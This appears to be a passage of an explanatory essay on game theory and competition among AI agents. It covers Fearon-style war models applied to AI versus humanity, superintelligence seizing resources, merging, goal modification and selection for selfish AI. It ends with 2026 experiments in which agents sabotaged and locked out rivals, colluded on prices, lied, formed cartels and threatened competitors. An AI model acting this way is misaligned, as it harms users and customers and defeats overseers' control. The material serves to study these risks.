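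Each machine can expect 0.5 × (80 + 900) = 490 units from fighting now. Splitting every delivery evenly would give each of them 500, so both should prefer that. In the second month, however, the paperclip machine could expect 0.9 × (80 + 800) = 792 units from a fight, compared with 450 from keeping the agreement. It would then demand at least 792 of the remaining 900 units, leaving at most 108 for the staple machine. Even if the paperclip machine gives up the whole first delivery today, the staple machine can expect at most 208 units in total, so it does better to attack now for an expected 490.

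The paperclip machine would promise an even split, because it too would get more that way than by fighting now, but nothing will make it keep that promise next month. A court that could enforce the agreement would prevent the fight, and so would a smaller rise in the paperclip machine's chance of winning. If that chance rose only to 55%, the staple machine could take the whole first delivery and 400 of the next 900 units. Each machine would end up with 500 units, and neither would gain by attacking later.

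### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humanity. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. By war, Goldstein means any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict, so AI systems could wage one without a government, either as a swarm of copies or by rebelling inside an existing country.

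He concludes that there is a significant chance of such a war, though he doesn't give a number, and that both of Fearon's causes are especially likely to apply. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. Human enemies have often fought before and know roughly what the other side's weapons can do, whereas AI systems and people would have no such record. Some familiar weapons, such as poison gas, might have no effect on software.

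Goldstein argues that AI systems and people may disagree about who would win a fight because they may interpret the same evidence in very different ways. This is his answer to the objection that, when a contest is hard to predict, both sides might admit their ignorance and settle on even odds. He also expects people to be overconfident, because many assume that AI systems will always be docile. In the steel example, people who were certain of victory would expect 80 units from a fight, and an AI system that gave itself only a 30% chance would expect 24. Together they would want 104 units, so there would be no deal.

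The second cause is growth in AI capabilities. AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may eventually improve themselves. Like the staple machine, people would then have a reason to act before the balance of power shifts. Goldstein compares this to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. A bargain may itself shift power too. If people let an AI system improve itself, it will be stronger in the next negotiation, and if the system accepts an off-switch, it will be weaker. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift some power.

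This part of the argument treats AI systems as a single side that grows stronger over time. But a particular system might expect its developers to replace it with a more capable one that has different goals. The older system would lose by waiting, so it might be the one with a reason to act early.

Goldstein also asks whether a war would stay limited once it had begun. In his example, each side chooses between limited and total war, with these payoffs for the side that is choosing:

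| Its own choice | The other side limits the war | The other side wages total war |
|---|---|---|
| Limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both show restraint, but restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to show it too. If a side puts that chance at exactly 50%, either choice has an expected value of 0.2. Human enemies often coordinate on a line that both can easily recognise, such as a river, a border or the difference between soldiers and civilians. These limits work partly because each side has something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or cities to protect, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

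To address these causes of war, Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and making AI systems more like people. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, and the right to own property and sign contracts, so that they would lose valuable trade if they went to war.

Some of these proposals conflict. AI systems that reasoned like people would be easier for people to predict, but Goldstein also suggests building systems that think in very different ways, so that they would struggle to organise against people. The two sides might also fight over a limit on growth.

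The same model applies to the countries that build AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, uses Fearon's two causes to argue that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. The post treats the commitment problem as the more important of the two. A state that expects a rival to gain an overwhelming advantage has little reason to trust the rival's promises about how it will use that advantage.

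### What trade can and can't prevent

Trade makes peace more valuable, and an agent can gain from trading even with one that is worse at everything. Economists call this the law of comparative advantage. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
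|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To make 30 of each alone | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each by trading | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But it still saves an hour by baking 30 extra buns in 8 hours and trading them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, which would have taken it 9 hours to make. Sylvania saves 5 hours, because it spends 15 hours making those hot dogs instead of 20 baking the buns.

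The law of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking the other side's resources by force. Suppose the paperclip machine can make three boxes of paperclips from each unit of steel, and the staple machine holds 40 units. The staple machine could cut wire for the paperclip machine, saving it effort worth 10 boxes. But the paperclip machine could make 120 boxes from the 40 units. If seizing them uses up resources worth 30 boxes, the paperclip machine gains 90 boxes by theft and 10 by trade. It will prefer to trade only if theft would use up resources worth more than 110 boxes.

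In Fearon's model, too, a weak agent can end up with almost nothing. Suppose the paperclip machine has a 99% chance of winning a fight, and the fight would destroy only one of the 100 contested units. The staple machine can then expect about one unit from fighting. A peaceful bargain is still possible, but the paperclip machine will never offer more than two units.

In his 2024 essay, Yudkowsky argued against the claim that superintelligent AI systems would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources. Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, but his wealth doesn't mean he will give $77 to whoever asks.

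People could offer to work in return for the light, but a superintelligence that cared only about its income would refuse unless their work was worth more to it than its own use of the light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if their work were worth that much. Similarly, horses could still work after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of their hay.

Readers of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the LessWrong version of the essay, objected that it doesn't show that an AI would do better by taking than by trading. People might resist, and one critic doubted that the resources needed to kill them would be "literally zero". Defenders replied that sufficiently advanced technology would bring those resources close to zero, and that the essay needed only to refute the idea that trade is always the better option. Yudkowsky's essay does refute that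 idea. But whether a real AI system would rather take than trade depends on how much stronger it is, which the essay's hot dog example can't establish.

Another objection was that an AI system might care about people a little, and that even this could be enough because sparing the light would take so little of its income. If it valued people's survival at more than 4.5 ten-billionths of that income, it would leave the gap. Some readers answered that keeping people alive would take a larger share, because people also need air, food and an intact planet. Others pointed out that an AI system with one faint humanlike preference might have others, such as a desire for power over people. Another suggestion was that a superintelligence might treat people well to seem trustworthy to other superintelligences.

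### Compromise between different values

Agents that want different resources can gain far more from a bargain than two machines that both want steel. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine a society in which most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of future, and a small group wants as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other galaxy within reach, each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

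Moorhouse and MacAskill are much less hopeful about agents whose utility keeps rising in proportion to their resources, as it does for our two machines. Such agents can still gain if they find a *hybrid good*, something that both value highly. Suppose the machines invent a fastener that each values at 0.8 of a box of its own product. If they turned all 100 units of steel into fasteners, each would get the equivalent of 80 boxes, instead of the 50 it would get if they divided the steel equally. If each valued the fastener at only 0.4 of a box, they would do better to divide the steel. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect good hybrids to be rare, because the best use of a resource by each agent's values is probably very specific.

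Similar values don't necessarily make compromise easier. In one example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob would each probably gain more from a deal with Claudia than with each other, because they can't find an activity that counts as worshipping both gods.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn about threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Bob loses whether he gives in or she carries out the threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make ironclad contracts possible, which would remove much of the commitment problem. But an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise could presumably also bind itself to carry out a threat. They think even a small amount of carried-out threats could destroy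 much of the future's value, though they say they haven't studied the problem closely.

### Merging into one agent

Without an enforceable contract, an agent can go back on a bargain if it dislikes the result. Suppose the paperclip machine has a 90% chance of winning a fight. Both machines could avoid the losses of fighting by rolling a ten-sided die, with the paperclip machine taking everything on nine of the ten numbers. But if the paperclip machine loses the roll, it can still attack. The staple machine's chance of losing everything then rises from 90% to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 99%, so it has no reason to agree to the roll.

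If two competing agents merge, neither is left to break an agreement with the other. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two AI systems to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that each may hide information from the other. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have to manage employees who pursue their own interests. Two AI systems could build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and give it everything they own. The new system would have no employees with interests of their own, so Dai suggests that a whole society of AI systems might merge into one.

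### Choosing what the merged agent wants

The weighted average comes from a theorem of Harsanyi's. If every member of a group obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, the group's own preferences obey them too, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. For the two machines, this gives

U = w × u_P + (1 − w) × u_S

where w is the paperclip machine's weight, between 0 and 1. Treutlein, who works on decision theory, notes that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how to compare one agent's utility with another's, so the machines still have to settle the weights by some other means.

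Each machine must also expect to do at least as well by merging as by fighting. Suppose each machine values all its boxes equally and w is 0.51. The merged agent then turns all the steel into paperclips, for the same reason as the machine that was only 60% sure that paperclips were what mattered. The staple machine would get nothing, so it would rather fight and expect 40 units. With equal weights, the merged agent is indifferent to how the steel is divided.

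The result is all-or-nothing because the utilities are linear. If each machine's utility is instead the square root of the number of boxes of its preferred product, a merged agent with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 makes about 69 boxes of paperclips and 31 of staples.

The mathematician John Nash proposed another rule in 1950. Each agent works out how much better off it would be than without a deal, and they choose the outcome that makes the product of these gains as large as possible. The machines expect 40 units each from a fight, so if x is the paperclip machine's share, they maximise

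(x − 40) × (60 − x)

| Paperclip machine's share | Its gain | Staple machine's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 15 | 75 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 55 | 15 | 5 | 75 |
| 59 | 19 | 1 | 19 |

Nash's rule splits the steel 50–50. It also doesn't require comparing different agents' utilities. If we multiply all the staple machine's utilities by ten, every product of utilities becomes ten times larger, so the best split stays the same.

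Under Nash's rule, an agent still gets more if it can make having no deal worse for the other side. Suppose the staple machine could wreck the paperclip machine's yard in a fight, so that the paperclip machine would expect only 20 units from fighting while the staple machine would still expect 40. The rule then gives the paperclip machine 40 units and the staple machine 60. The staple machine gains 10 units from the threat without carrying it out.

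Dai soon found a case in which no weighted sum works. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), one AI system gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and another gets 1 if at least 60% becomes staples. They can't both succeed. With equal weights, a merged system would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the system with the other goal would refuse to merge. Dai thinks each would agree only if it had close to an even chance of success. But an agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a coin flip between two outcomes to the better of the two, so the merged system would have no reason to use the coin flip that the two original systems want.

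The two systems could flip the coin first and then build an agent with the winner's goal. That agent would be an ordinary maximiser, but the loser would have to accept the result. The chance of success each system needs in order to agree to a merger also depends on what it expects without one. If a war would give each a 30% chance of success, each should accept a merger that offers a better chance.

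### When the two sides believe different things

Dai's other example in the same post involves beliefs. Two AI systems find a safe with a combination lock. Each try costs $1, or 2 units of utility, and the contents are worth 3 units. Each system is 90% sure of a different combination. Acting alone, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from its try, which is more than the cost. A merged system that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance and expect only 1.35 units from a try, so it wouldn't try either. Both systems can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

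The AI researcher Andrew Critch showed that, under an efficient compromise, the merged agent evaluates each side's utility by that side's own beliefs instead of averaging the two sides' beliefs. After each observation, the agent multiplies each side's weight by the probability that side had given to that observation, so the side whose beliefs predict better counts for more over time.

Suppose the machines merge with equal weights. The paperclip machine thinks the next delivery has an 80% chance of coming by rail, and the staple machine thinks the chance is 40%. If it comes by rail, the weights are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.4, so the paperclip machine has two thirds of the total. If it comes by road, the ratio is 0.2 to 0.6, and the staple machine has three quarters. If their utilities are linear, the machine with more weight then gets all the steel.

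In effect, the machines have made a bet. The paperclip machine expects 80 units from it and the staple machine expects 60, so both prefer it to a guaranteed 50. Their disagreement makes the merger more attractive to both, whereas it made a settlement impossible when both expected to win a fight. After the delivery, one of them will have lost everything and will want to withdraw, so the merger has to be irreversible.

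### Could AI systems check one another's goals?

Dai later argued in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AI systems will probably cooperate more easily and on a larger scale than people can, with merging as the main example. The argument depends on each side being able to confirm what the merged agent will pursue.

An AI system can't prove much by showing another its source code, because it might be running different code or have a second copy elsewhere. In 2008, Dai proposed that the two systems build a new one together and check it during construction, which seems much easier than checking each other. The paperclip and staple machines could agree on a design, build it in a workshop that both can watch, and transfer their steel to it one unit at a time. If either stopped, the other would stop too, so a cheater would gain only about one unit at any stage.

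This protects the steel that both machines can count. It doesn't reveal a hidden stockpile or a spare copy of one machine that will start up after the merger. If both machines are supposed to shut down at the end, whichever shuts down last may also be able to tamper with the new agent.

Building a new agent together helps less if the agent learns its goals in training. The machines could watch every step and still not know which goals it had learned, like the company that couldn't tell whether its robot had learned to fetch steel rods or red things. They also can't easily combine their own goals if they can't find them in their networks. Defenders of merging reply that the systems would only have to isolate the parts that encode their values, and that systems whose values are easy to isolate would gain an advantage by forming alliances. But a system's values may be so entangled with the rest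 of its network that nobody can separate them. The probes that Mazeika and colleagues used could recover much of a model's ranking of outcomes, but that ranking may not show a partner what the model would do with the steel it was given.

Ordinary agreements may also be harder to enforce between AI systems than between people, because the police can find a person who breaks a contract, while a program might copy itself to another computer and disappear. Dai suggests that minds that can't merge could instead modify themselves to pursue the same combined goal, with a trusted third party checking the changes. He points out that this process might stop when only two groups are left, because no third party would remain.

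AI systems' ability to cooperate can improve gradually, so early systems may depend on contracts and courts even if later ones can merge. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live safely among much more capable machines if the machines used the same laws to keep peace with people as with each other. Dai replies that machines able to merge wouldn't need those laws among themselves. He also thinks that an AI system that lets people shut it down or change its goals couldn't merge with one that doesn't, so the systems that are easiest for people to control might be left out of the most powerful alliances.

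## How competition can change agents' utility functions

The paperclip machine and the staple machine can fight, bargain or merge. Of these, only merging changes their utility functions, but competition can also change the goals in a population in two other ways. A machine might rewrite its own goal because its neighbours would treat it better if it had a different one. Or every machine might keep its goal, but those with certain goals might survive and copy themselves while the rest disappear. Either process could make the population's goals more alike, although agents with similar goals can still compete.

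### Changing a goal to win trust

Suppose the paperclip machine promises the staple machine ten units of steel from the next delivery in return for help today. Once it has the help, handing over the steel would only leave it with less, so it won't. The staple machine can foresee this, so it refuses to help. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) use a similar case to argue that an advanced AI system may want to rewrite its utility function. If the paperclip machine gives itself a strong dislike of breaking promises, and the staple machine can see that it has, the promise becomes believable and both can gain.

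They give three conditions that probably cover most such changes. The system must expect the change to help according to its old utility function, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its utility function. A system that quickly became the most powerful agent anywhere would not care how other agents treat it, so it would probably keep its utility function.

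The new goal need not be friendly. Suppose two agents must split $100, and both get nothing if they disagree. An agent that changes its goal so that it would hate to receive less than $80 can probably get $80, but if both agents make this change, neither gets anything.

Honesty can also be a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI system defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong stays away, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who can't tell only raids the fields. If the system can't lie, it will say when the castle is strong, so attackers will infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and it will lose the castle half the time. If everyone knows the system can lie, attackers can't tell whether the castle is strong, so it loses only what is in the fields.

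### The model

To see how far such changes might go, Miller and colleagues imagine many AI systems that meet in random pairs every day. Each pair plays a game in which both do well by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. They can reliably agree to cooperate only if their utility functions show that they intend to. Each system gives a share p of its utility function's weight to influencing other agents and the rest (1 − p) to its original goals. A system with a higher p gets more resources, because other agents would rather have an ally that cares 51% about not betraying friends than one that cares 50%.

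The model doesn't specify how fast resources rise with p. Suppose the paperclip machine gets 20 + 100p units of steel if its rivals stay as they are, and uses a share 1 − p of its steel for paperclips:

| p | Steel | Boxes of paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 119 | 1.2 |

The machine does best by its original goal when p is 0.4. It then makes more paperclips than before, even though its new goal gives them less weight. Above 0.4, the extra steel no longer makes up for the smaller share that goes into paperclips.

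Severe competition can force p higher. Miller and colleagues call an environment hyper-competitive if many AI systems need the same limited resources to survive, falling slightly behind nearby rivals is fatal, every system has the same technology, and they don't coordinate to reduce the competition. If every machine has a p of 0.4, one that moves to 0.41 gets a little more steel, and the others must follow or die. This repeats, pushing p towards 1. The paperclip machine accepts each increase because it prefers making 1.2 boxes to making none.

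If the supply of steel is fixed, the machines gain nothing when they all raise p equally. If ten machines share 600 units and have equal values of p, each gets 60. Each then makes 36 boxes when p is 0.4, but only 0.6 of a box when p is 0.99. They would all prefer to agree on a maximum value of p. But a machine could promise to stay below the maximum and then exceed it in a way that only one useful neighbour could see.

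The hyper-competitive conditions are extreme. Companies with slightly worse products than their rivals often survive for years, and a machine with similar leeway could keep p near 0.4.

### What the other agents can see

If the staple machine couldn't detect a change in the paperclip machine's utility function, it would treat the paperclip machine the same as before, so the paperclip machine would have no reason to change it. Miller and colleagues suggest that AI systems might show one another their code, or submit it to a program that reveals only their utility functions. A system's actions may also reveal its goals, because acting against them to fool others would leave it with less progress toward them.

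The paperclip machine would do even better by pretending to change, since it would gain its neighbours' trust and could still use all its steel for paperclips. Or it might really change but hide a program that restores the old goal later. The changed machine wouldn't want the old goal back, so it would have to use resources to search its own code for such a program, and its partners would worry that it had missed one. Both problems make changing less worthwhile.

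These problems are worse for systems that learn their goals in training, for the same reason that merging would be hard for them. Their partners would have to judge them by their behaviour, so there would be much less reason for p to rise.

### Does the change still serve the old goal?

The paperclip machine refused to switch to staples because it judged the change by its present goal. In the table above, the same test favours a change, because the machine makes 36 boxes with a p of 0.4 and only 20 with a p of 0. Keeping its goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but not when other agents will reward the agent enough for changing.

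Miller and colleagues present this as a challenge to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which says that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal in every environment. A more intelligent system would understand bargaining better and might rewrite itself differently, so its goal would depend partly on its intelligence. Their argument doesn't affect a weak version, which says only that each combination is possible in some environment.

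A defender of goal preservation can reply that the agent still pursues its old goal, because it chooses the change to serve that goal. This is true at the moment of the change. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies makes itself hate green paperclips, so that the enemies will produce them to hurt it. This serves the original goal because more paperclips get made, but it harms the later machine, which hates the green ones.

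The reply doesn't show that the old goal will keep its influence, because the agent makes its later choices using the new utility function. In another example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that gives half the weight to each product. A powerful system that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose a war would leave 40 boxes of each product, while giving in would produce 150 boxes of thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the allies' current utility function, war is worth 40 and giving in is worth 75, so they give in. The former paperclip maximiser has agreed to both changes and now hates paperclips.

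When it made the first change, the machine could have prevented this by adding a rule against any later change that would reduce the expected number of paperclips. Miller and colleagues expect such rules to stop the weight on paperclips from ever reaching zero. But in a hyper-competitive environment, a machine that keeps the rule could fall behind and die if a rival without one can gain a slight advantage by giving up its original goal completely.

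### Similar goals and continued competition

Miller and colleagues suggest that the surviving systems might converge on nearly the same utility function, one optimised for survival. They would then no longer disagree about whether to make paperclips or staples, but they could still compete for the steel, because "I survive" is an indexical goal, like "steel for me".

The systems might not converge, because the best goal can depend on the other systems' goals. Suppose two machines compete for 10 units of steel. An aggressive machine takes all 10 from a passive one, two passive machines get 5 each, and two aggressive machines lose 5 each by fighting. If half the machines are aggressive, both kinds average 2.5 units. Passive machines do better than aggressive ones if more than half are aggressive, and worse if fewer than half are, so competition can keep both kinds in the population.

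### Selection among AI systems

Selection can favor some utility functions over others even if no agent can edit its own. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems meet these conditions without genes, because people adapt them to different tasks, new versions build on old ones, and users adopt some systems more than others.

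Even a small advantage in growth can let one type of machine dominate a population after many generations. Suppose 99 out of 100 machines use some of their steel to make paperclips, while the other one uses all of its steel to copy itself, and its line grows 10% faster per generation. Its descendants will make up about 54% of the population after 50 generations and about 99% after 100, although no machine has changed its goal.

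Hendrycks expects the most successful AI systems to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind, often at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, a system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will generally perform better. A system deeply embedded in a company's daily work is also more likely to stay in use than one that is easy to switch off.

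He adds that systems able to edit their own values might come to value spreading for its own sake, because caring about anything else would put them at a disadvantage. He calls this "fitness convergence". If each system wants only its own line to spread, that goal is indexical, like "I survive".

The main objection is that developers decide which systems to copy, so they could keep the traits they want, as dog breeders do. Hendrycks replies that developers' choices mostly reflect what will keep them competitive, and that if one developer rejects a selfish but effective system, another may build it. Tests can also miss traits that appear only outside them. Volkswagen, for instance, installed software that made its cars' engines run differently during emissions tests. Once people depend on a system, it may also be too late to select against it.

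Hendrycks says that, on this view, nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection. This answers the objection partly by redefining the term. If natural selection includes every choice a company makes to stay competitive, we can't infer from its presence which traits will spread. Buyers might, for example, pay more for a system that obeys the law. Hendrycks lists both being useful and only appearing useful as traits that could help a system spread. Which spreads faster depends on how well buyers can tell the difference.

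Lewontin's conditions therefore imply that there will be some selection, but not that it will be stronger than developers' efforts to make AI systems safe. According to Hendrycks, selection pressure will be high if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many different kinds of them, or if economic or international competition is intense. He urges companies and countries to cooperate to reduce that competition.

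### Can competition produce good values?

In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge (2025) doubts that fierce competition would leave only identical agents trying to spread. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that is mostly the same everywhere, yet they remain diverse. One reason is that when a species becomes very common, other species do well by specialising in countering it, much as passive machines did better when most machines were aggressive.

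Millidge argues that human kindness also evolved under competition, because groups that cooperate are stronger than individuals who fight one another. Anger at cheats evolved to protect that cooperation. AI systems might develop similar values if they have roughly equal power, can gain from working together, and remember how others have treated them. But some may be far more powerful than the rest. A system that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staplers also have less to trade with each other than two people who each want many different things.

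Hendrycks agrees that AI systems might cooperate with one another, but expects them to gain little from cooperating with people once they are far more capable than we are.

Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can goodness compete?*, asks whether good values would lose a long competition even if people could build AI systems that faithfully pursued them. He is fairly hopeful about arms races and similar contests, in which both sides would be better off if they agreed to hold back. The machines whose goal was a maximum for p were in that position.

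He is more worried about competitors whose values give them an inherent advantage. Some writers assume that good agents can avoid this problem by copying their rivals' best strategies (the *strategy-stealing assumption*). An agent that wants people to flourish could gather resources in the same way as a paperclip maximiser, and differ only in how it finally used them. By the same reasoning, a patient paperclip maximiser could put off making paperclips until it had won, although it might never make any if the competition never ended.

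The assumption could fail against what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" value systems, which care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Suppose an agent could reach the next galaxy 1% faster by burning everything in the present one. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for people or paperclips would lose most of what it valued, while a locust-like agent would lose nothing it valued. The locust-like agent would also have no interest in an agreement to stop, because it wants to burn resources.

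Carlsmith lists other possible disadvantages of good values. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, may have to protect fragile human bodies, and may stop to consider whether a strategy causes suffering while a less careful rival goes ahead. How much locust-like agents would gain from their advantage depends on facts about space travel and warfare that nobody knows yet, such as whether a small force could defend a galaxy against a large one.

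The obvious protection is to stop such agents from arising, or from growing strong enough to win. That could mean banning the creation of locust-like AI systems, or enforcing limits on reproduction, military power and the settlement of space. Carlsmith finds these measures frightening, because a body strong enough to enforce them could become a tyranny or end growth and discovery. He also thinks a locust-like world might be less bleak than it sounds, since its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might well be conscious. He still thinks the best futures would require a lot of control over competition, at least where locust-like values are involved.

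## What AI agents with incompatible tasks have done

Several experiments from 2026 give some evidence of how often current AI agents with opposed goals fight and how often they settle, which can't be worked out from theory alone. The best known is in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of tests that Anthropic ran mostly on its own Claude models.

### Three agents and one program

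Each run began with a Python program and three agents, all instances of the same Claude model. Each agent had to rewrite the program's backend, the part that runs on a server, in a different language. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* lists the languages as Go, Rust and TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours in each run and did 120 runs with each model.

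A backend can't be written entirely in Go and entirely in Rust, whereas two machines that both need steel can split it. If three agents each have a different language, and each gets a utility of 1 when the backend ends up entirely in its own language and 0 otherwise, at most one of them can score above 0.

Every model Anthropic tested started a turf war. The agents quickly assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose, and they sabotaged the others' work more and more aggressively while protecting their own. They were wrong about the others' motives, since each agent was following a different instruction. This mistake differs from the one in Fearon's account of war, in which states may fight because they misjudge each other's strength.

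Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. Most runs with the earlier models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful runs, the agents realised that their instructions conflicted, apologised in writing, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in.

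In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by force before the agents undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic therefore finds no simple link between capability and cooperation, since a more capable model can also lock its rivals out sooner. It suggests that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. The models also differ in their training, so comparing a few of them can't show how much of the difference in behavior comes from capability.

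Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, told TechRadar that conflict is "a foreseeable outcome" when autonomous systems have competing objectives and the means to act. That fits the start of the runs, since the models all had incompatible tasks and all started fighting. It fits the end less well, because how the fight ended depended heavily on the model.

The percentages describe what happened after Anthropic created a conflict, so they can't be used to estimate how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. Anthropic says something it saw in real-world deployment inspired the experiment, but gives no details. The agents could also lock one another out of the shared machine, which a cautious employer might not allow. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment.

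### Sellers that cooperated

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price. Each had to maximise its own profit. This goal is indexical, meaning it refers to whoever holds it, so the sellers had different utility functions even though their instructions were the same. Economists call this kind of market a Bertrand game, and in its simplest form customers buy from the seller with the lowest price.

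Suppose three sellers pay 10 for each item and 90 customers want one each. If all three charge 16, each sells 30 items and makes a profit of 180. A seller that cuts its price to 15 takes every customer and makes 450. But if the others match the cut, each makes only 150, and if the price keeps falling to 10, none of them makes a profit. All three would do better to keep the price at 16.

When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one pointed out that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the sellers still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. Agents with different objectives can therefore cooperate, though in this case their customers pay more. In the example, the 90 customers pay 540 more in total at a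 price of 16 than at 10.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes earlier work in which language-model agents with competing profit goals colluded without an explicit agreement and divided markets between them. In one study, curbing the collusion required strict enforcement by an institution. Many of these experiments involved only two agents and fixed rules for how they could interact, so the results may not carry over to larger and less orderly markets.

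Agents that can communicate don't always cooperate. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and cheated at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards.

Training can also change how the same kind of agent treats its rivals. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses an example in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals after Anthropic had trained it to do business tasks and resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Anderson warns that developers have to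 avoid both the risk of collusion among agents that readily go along with others and the risk of turf wars among agents that stick firmly to their own tasks.

### Similar agents and a crowded queue

Anthropic also asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no way to coordinate, and they soon wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second, even though nobody had given them opposed goals. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

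The agents competed because each was trying to get its own jobs through a system with limited capacity. An agent that sends requests more often than its neighbours may get more jobs accepted, so each has a reason to send more. When they all increase their requests equally, none gains a larger share, just as the machines in Miller and colleagues' model gained nothing when they all raised p together.

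Agents built on the same model are especially prone to this because they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In an early version of a game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their copy of the code. *Theory of Scene* (2026) calls a related problem the "symmetry trap". Identical agents that act at the same time without communicating fail to divide up targets that several of them want, and they also fail to converge when they need to choose the same target.

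Two agents that seek the same kind of thing can therefore interfere with each other more than two agents with unrelated tasks, as with the two models that sought the same parrot.

### Tasks that only seem incompatible

A backend can't be in three languages at once, but many conflicting requests can be reconciled with some thought. If one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another wants an option to sort it in descending order, their agents may rewrite the same line of code in incompatible ways, even though a single line could do both.

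Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested pairs of coding agents on tasks like this. They call the tasks contradictory, but they checked that each pair had a joint solution. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 were as follows:

| How the agents worked | Both requests met |
|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% |
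| Two agents, one after the other | 54% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% |
| Two agents at once, aware of each other | 26% |
| Two agents at once, able to exchange messages | 20% |
| The same, but each also sees the other's request and has to solve both | 56% |

The gain from telling the agents about each other was too small to distinguish from chance. Letting them exchange messages didn't help much either, and they sometimes agreed on a correct design but still produced code that wouldn't combine. The agents in the last row had both more information and a common goal, so the result doesn't show which contributed more to the large improvement.

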